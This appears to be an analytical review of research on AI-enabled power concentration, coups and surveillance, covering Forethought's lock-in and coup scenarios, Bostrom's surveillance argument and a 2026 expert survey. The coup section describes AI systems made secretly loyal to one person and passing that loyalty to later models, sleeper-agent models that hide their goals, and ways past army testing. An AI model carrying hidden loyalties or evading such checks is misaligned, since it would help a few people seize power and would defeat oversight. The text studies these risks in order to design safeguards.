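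Most newer work on repressive countries relies on interviews. In *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (2024), Murray, Fussey and colleagues report that activists, journalists and others in Uganda and Zimbabwe censored themselves and became wary of the people they worked with. Interviews can't measure how common this is, and they miss anyone too frightened to take part. But they cover people who are trying to organise, while studies of traffic to Wikipedia articles on topics such as car bombs mostly cover people who are not.

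These effects all depend on what people believe. A secret system would frighten nobody until the first arrests, and strong legal protections wouldn't reassure people who expect officials to break them. More capable AI could strengthen the effects once people hear that it can identify who wrote an anonymous comment, though they might also grow used to it. The habits that Penney measured have also changed. Someone who would once have read an encyclopedia article may now ask a chatbot, often telling the company that runs it why they want to know.

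## Scenario analysis and expert surveys on permanent concentration of power

No government has yet had AI that could keep it in power indefinitely, so court cases and statistics can't show whether this is possible. Researchers have instead worked out step by step how it might happen and asked experts how likely it is.

### How AI might make a regime permanent

The most detailed account is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They argue that such AI would make it possible to build an institution that pursued a chosen set of values for millions of years. Most of the world's economic and military powers would have to agree to set it up and let it defend itself. *AGI and Lock-in* says little about how likely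 this is, because its argument is about what would be feasible.

The analysis begins with the reasons governments have fallen in the past. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, but a world government would have no foreign enemies. Soldiers and officials have often joined coups or let them happen, whereas AI systems that reliably shared the regime's goals would do neither. New technologies have changed what people value and who has power. Rulers also die, and their successors may want something different.

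Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, stress that totalitarian regimes have been vulnerable when a dictator died, and that an AI would be hard to kill. Succession may matter less than this suggests, because an analysis by Anders Sandberg, cited by Finnveden and colleagues, indicates that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer. Ending succession crises would therefore do little to protect a regime that still depended on people who could overthrow it.

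A permanent regime also needs to keep its goals the same. Written constitutions leave gaps that later judges have to fill. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that founders could preserve a whole AI mind that had questioned them at length about difficult cases, so that later officials could ask it what the founders would have wanted.

Computers can copy a digital mind almost perfectly. Suppose each binary digit in a copy has a 1 per cent chance of being damaged each year, and damage to one copy doesn't affect the others. After a year, the majority reading of a digit will be wrong about 3 times in 10,000 with three copies, and about once in 80 million with nine. Repairing the copies every year stops errors from building up, and keeping them in different countries prevents one earthquake from destroying them all.

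An AI that keeps learning may come to apply the same values differently. For hard questions, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original system and let them vote. Voting removes random errors, but not errors that every copy makes for the same reason. Finnveden and colleagues admit they can't identify and exclude every source of drift. They are more confident about an institution that would give up economic growth and new technology, since it would have less to learn.

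All of this assumes people first find a way to make AI reliably pursue the goals they choose. If they never do but keep building more capable systems, Finnveden and colleagues think AI with other goals will probably end up ruling.

Loyal AI could also handle enforcement, in the extreme case with a separate AI system watching each person all the time. In 2022, renting computer hardware with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $87,600 a year. The price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between six and 300 per decade, so by 2032 the same hardware might cost between about $300 and $14,600 a year. Finnveden and colleagues think a society with AGI could easily afford this level of surveillance but probably wouldn't need it. If its soldiers and workers were all loyal machines, a regime could let people say almost anything. It would mainly have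 to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space.

| What a permanent regime needs | How AI might provide it | Need for data about citizens |
|---|---|---|
| No succession crisis | An AI ruler or adviser that doesn't die | None |
| Unchanging goals | Exact copies, error correction and regular resets | None, apart from records of what the founders wanted |
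| Soldiers and officials who never refuse | AI and robots that share the regime's goals | Very little |
| Enforcement against particular people | Automated penalties and arrests | A good deal, since the regime has to identify them |
| Early detection of opposition | AI that follows messages, meetings and purchases | A great deal |

Privacy protections can therefore interfere with early detection and some enforcement. They probably matter most while the regime still depends on people its opponents could win over. That period may be long, because a regime doesn't have to become permanent all at once. Finnveden and colleagues describe how it could first make itself secure for a few decades and then use that time to add further protection.

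Stability could also preserve good things, such as basic rights. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that would protect these rights and resist all change except through a few means it endorsed, such as voting. On Pettit's account, its citizens would be free only if the institution could not ignore their votes.

In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), Holden Karnofsky called lock-in one of the weakest parts of his case that this may be the most important century in history, and described his treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* fills in much of what he left out, including the engineering. It makes a good case that no known fact about computers or physics rules out a regime lasting millions of years, but it can't establish whether anyone will manage to build one.

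### Coups that need few people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a small group might first take control. It argues that, even in established democracies, AI could free such a group from relying on soldiers, officials and workers who might refuse to cooperate.

A head of state might replace soldiers and civil servants with AI that obeys him personally. This could begin without anyone planning a coup. An army preparing for war might train robots to obey both the law and the commander-in-chief, without settling which takes priority when they conflict. If he later gave an illegal order, the robots might carry it out.

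The head of an AI company could instead tell the AI systems that do its research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would pass this loyalty on to the next, and the army might eventually buy some of these systems. Researchers have already built simple "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they have a chance to act on them.

A few people might also keep the most capable AI for themselves. They could use it to design weapons, break into military computers or plan a campaign to weaken the courts, while everyone else had to defend themselves with less capable systems.

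Forethought describes several ways these advantages could lead to a coup, and its scenarios suggest how much each would depend on information about ordinary citizens.

| Route to power | What the plotters need | Data about ordinary citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI that obeys one leader | Influence over how the army trains and commands it | Hardly any |
| Hidden loyalties in military AI | Control of AI development and a way past the army's tests | Hardly any |
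| Hacking military AI | Far better hacking AI than the defenders have | Hardly any |
| A secretly built robot force | Factories, and AI that can design weapons | Hardly any |
| A coup by officers | Control of the AI that advises the rest of the army | Hardly any |
| Gradual takeover by an elected leader | Exclusive use of AI for strategy, persuasion and law enforcement | Possibly a great deal |

Privacy protections would help most against a gradual takeover. In Forethought's scenario, a head of state uses AI to win landslide elections with carefully targeted messages, monitor the population and choose which opponents to take to court. Eventually he can dissolve the legislature with little resistance. Purpose limitation and keeping databases separate could slow him down, especially while judges could still constrain him.

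For the other routes, the plotters might need to find a few hundred generals and ministers, but they wouldn't need ordinary citizens' bank records. After the coup, the new rulers might want much more information to prevent a revolt, though AI workers would make them less vulnerable to strikes and civil disobedience than earlier dictators were.

None of this gives the probability of a coup. If a route has five steps, each with a 70 per cent chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, the whole route has about a 17 per cent chance. Adding detail to a scenario can make it more convincing even though it lowers the chance that events will match it exactly. But there may be many routes, and six independent ones with a 5 per cent chance each would give about a 26 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. Forethought calls the risk "alarmingly high" without calculating it this way. Most of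 its scenarios require AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as hacking and designing weapons. AI has come much closer to that level since April 2025, though armies still consist mainly of people.

### Forethought's safeguards

Forethought's proposed safeguards restrict the AI and the people who run it, with hardly any mention of citizens' data. Companies would train their models to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone insert hidden loyalties. Independent auditors would examine each model, its training data and the code used to train it. A digital fingerprint of the finished model would reveal whether anyone had altered it later. Armies would buy AI from several suppliers, and no single person would command enough of it to stage a coup.

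Forethought also wants companies to share their most capable systems with people who could use them to resist a takeover. It thinks AI that gives strategic advice should usually be available to everyone. Systems for hacking would go first to the people who defend important networks, and several government bodies would oversee any systems that could design weapons. Forethought opposes merging AI development into one national project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks, because a merger might leave nobody outside the project able to check its work.

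Some of these rules would be difficult to write. A rule that an AI must obey the law, for example, has to specify what the AI should do when a president and a court disagree about what the law is. Buying from several suppliers may give less protection than it appears to. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. If a third of an army's robots joined a coup, the other two-thirds would protect against it only if someone could order them to intervene in time.

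A leader who wanted to seize power might remove the safeguards. Forethought replies that a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself. But the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows that a government may not need to, since it can exclude a supplier that won't accept its terms.

Forethought's other reply is more persuasive. Many people who would seize power given an easy opportunity might never make the effort to create one. A safeguard that a determined leader could remove in a year might therefore still prevent many coups.

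### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) describes circumstances in which a society might not survive without surveillance, which the argument so far has treated as a danger. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, representing beneficial ideas, or shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

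Nick Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing terrible things, nobody can reliably stop states from doing them, and people have a wide range of motives.

In one of Bostrom's examples, anyone can make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and batteries. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use it to destroy a city whatever the punishment. One in a million of the world's eight billion people is 8,000, and if the police stopped 99.9 per cent of them, the remaining eight could still destroy eight cities. Governments could not prevent this by banning glass. Bostrom concludes that survival might require extremely effective preventive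 policing, which means catching people while they are still preparing an attack.

Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI interprets the images and sound in real time. If it detects something suspicious, it alerts an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone. Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, covering everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world income.

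The imagined system has quite sophisticated privacy protections. It blurs intimate parts of the body, can hide faces until they are needed for an investigation, and closely monitors its own officers. But it would make even privately held encryption keys nearly useless, because the cameras would capture whatever people typed.

Bostrom told Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He gives no overall verdict on whether governments should build such a system, but he argues that waiting for proof that they need one would be risky, because building it would take years and instructions for a new weapon could spread in hours. A government could build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off, although Bostrom accepts that this would make oppression more likely.

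### Surveillance as a cause of lock-in

Hendrycks and colleagues take the danger from terrorists with AI very seriously, but warn that intense surveillance could easily overcorrect and lead to a permanent totalitarian regime. Bostrom himself says that better social control could protect despots from rebellion. He also thinks that some "black balls", his term for technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them, would require strong global governance, since watching individuals doesn't stop states from attacking one another. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, there might be no freer country left to show that people could live differently.

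Surveillance for weapons would also be hard to separate from surveillance for dissent. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a permanent regime would need to find anyone building weapons of mass destruction, and that any civilisation wishing to avoid destruction would have to do the same. A system that could reliably catch 8,000 secret bomb-makers could presumably also catch as many people planning a revolution.

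Whether to accept universal surveillance therefore depends on two risks that nobody can measure well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without it the chance of a catastrophe that ends civilisation is 0.1 per cent a year, or about 10 per cent over a century. Suppose also that surveillance removes that risk completely, but that a tyrant might capture the system and never be removed, with a chance of 0.2 per cent a year, or about 18 per cent over a century. Someone who considers the two outcomes equally bad should reject the system, but if the yearly chance of capture were 0.05 per cent, they should accept it.

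Bostrom's argument is strongest if an easy way to cause mass destruction exists and defences against it don't. He presents his figure of one person in a million as plausible but gives no evidence that so many people would destroy a city. But a much smaller number might be enough if each could kill millions, so showing that his figure is too high wouldn't refute him.

### Checks that reveal less

Some researchers think that governments could detect serious threats without learning so much about everyone. In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bomb-sniffing dog. Airport guards who open every bag see people's medicines and letters as well as any bombs. A dog tells the guards only whether a bag is safe.

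Ben Garfinkel, a co-author who studies AI governance, attributes the difficulty to information being "lumpy", meaning that an institution that needs one fact often has to collect many others with it. He argues that technology could separate the needed fact from the rest, so that better security would not always require more intrusion.

Structured transparency is the aim of controlling who can learn what, when, and what they can do with it. One technique is secure multiparty computation, in which several computers work out an answer together without any of them seeing the original data. Suppose the police want to know how much of a dangerous chemical someone has bought from three shops, which sold 3, 4 and 5 kilograms. Each shop splits its figure into three random parts that add up to it, and sends one part to each of three computers.

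| | Computer A | Computer B | Computer C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shop | 8 | −9 | 4 | 3 |
| Second shop | −2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Third shop | 6 | 7 | −8 | 5 |
| Sum | 12 | 3 | −3 | 12 |

Each computer adds up the parts it received, and the three sums together give the correct total of 12 kilograms. No computer has seen what any shop sold. Real systems choose the random parts so that a single part reveals nothing. They can also hide the total, so the police learn only whether it is above a legal limit.

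Similar methods could help with what Trask and colleagues call the recursive oversight problem. An inspector who checks whether officials misuse private files normally has to read those files, so somebody then has to check the inspector. With the right cryptography, an inspector could run an agreed test on the files, receive only the result and prove that the test had run correctly. This could let a small organisation audit a powerful one without creating a new privacy risk.

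Garfinkel thought in 2020 that secure multiparty computation was still far too slow and difficult for most uses, and that nobody knew how practical it would become. It also keeps the shops' figures secret only if the operator of at least one of the three computers refuses to share its parts with the others. Independent organisations might provide that protection if each ran one computer, but departments under the same dictator would not, because the dictator could order them all to share.

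Whoever chooses the question also has a lot of power. Software that searches for bomb-making materials could just as discreetly search for printing equipment or donations to a banned party. Privacy tools can enforce almost any rule about information, including one that serves a tyrant. Trask and colleagues propose "flow governance", which would require several parties to agree before anyone could change how the system used information. They also acknowledge that somebody could train an algorithm on encrypted data, add differential privacy, and still use what it learned to manipulate people.

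With structured transparency, officers monitoring Bostrom's freedom tags might see nothing except evidence of a bomb. That would be a large improvement for the wearers, but the government would still have a camera around every neck, and a later ruler could try to change what the tags transmitted.

### Watching the powerful

In *The Transparent Society* (1998), the physicist and science-fiction writer David Brin expected cameras to spread whatever the law said, so he thought the important question was who could see the pictures. He imagined two cities full of cameras, one where only the police can watch and another where any citizen can look through any public camera, including those inside police headquarters. Brin preferred the second city because its citizens could hold the police to account.

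Equal access to the pictures wouldn't give citizens equal power. A shopkeeper who watches the police chief take a bribe can't arrest him, and if the chief controls the courts, the pictures may achieve nothing. Openness about everyone would also expose members of the opposition to each other, their employers and the government. This would discourage people from joining, as fear of surveillance often does.

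But Brin's concern about the powerful applies to AI-enabled coups. A human conspiracy has to recruit people, and any of them may talk. Forethought describes plots in which AI does nearly all the work, so records of what the AI did might be the only evidence. It expects company heads to demand unmonitored access to the most capable models, perhaps by arguing that monitoring slows them down or creates legal risks. If a general right to privacy covered such use, it could help powerful people hide a plot against everyone else.

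Forethought proposes that companies log and review how their staff, including the most senior executives, use AI. The companies would report who was using the most computing power and for what, and some of these reports would go to members of every major party in the legislature. The AI would alert independent outsiders if anyone asked it to help with a coup.

This kind of monitoring can be much narrower than Bostrom's. Suppose software flags one in a million innocent users each day. Monitoring 100 million ordinary users would produce about 100 false alarms a day, each of which might lead someone to read a stranger's conversations. There would be only about one false alarm every three years if the software monitored 1,000 people with unrestricted access to the most capable models.

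Deciding whom to watch is the difficult part. A government could call a union leader or a popular journalist powerful and demand access to their messages in the name of transparency. A safer rule would require transparency only from people who control something specific, such as military AI or a very large data centre, and only about how they use that control. A general would then have to accept a record of every order he gave to a drone, but could still write to his doctor in private. Someone outside the general's command would have to keep the record.

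### The Delphi study of 2026

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent survey on the likelihood of such dangers. In it, 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 kinds of risk from AI using the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire, read one another's anonymous ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

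For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the following five years. They did this once on the assumption that governments and companies took no further measures against AI risks, and again on the assumption that they took practical, cost-effective ones. These are the five risks with the highest average severity if nobody took further measures:

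| Risk | Average severity, out of 5 | Average chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5 per cent |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6 per cent |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0 per cent |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0 per cent |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8 per cent |

Power centralisation ranked fourth in severity, but the differences are too small to mean much. Even with practical measures in place, the experts gave it an 11 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues also asked all the experts, whatever their field, to name the three risks that worried them most. Power centralisation came second, chosen by 23.5 per cent, after weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 per cent.

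The 18 per cent covers a wider range of outcomes than a permanent dictatorship by 2030. The full name of the category was "Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", so it included inequality. An outcome could count as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or harm such as "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". The experts may therefore have had different outcomes in mind, such as a dictatorship or a few companies taking most of the profits from AI.

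The average also hides disagreement. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, especially for certain risks, including power centralisation, since there is no historical record to go by. An average of 18 per cent could mean that every expert said 18, or that a fifth of them said 70 and the rest said 5. The published margin of error, from 12.1 to 24.8 per cent, describes uncertainty about the average, not the range of individual opinions.

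The experts may have been more worried than other informed people. Many had chosen to work on AI risk, some had volunteered for the survey, and about four-fifths came from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. The experts answered before the 2026 advances in AI, which might have raised or lowered their estimates.

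A survey like this is good evidence that many people who study AI consider concentrated power one of its most serious risks. It gives no evidence about whether privacy laws would help, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work. They did ask who should act, and for most of the 24 risks the experts gave the main responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments and regulators. But Forethought thinks the leaders of AI companies and heads of state are among the people most likely to use AI to seize power.
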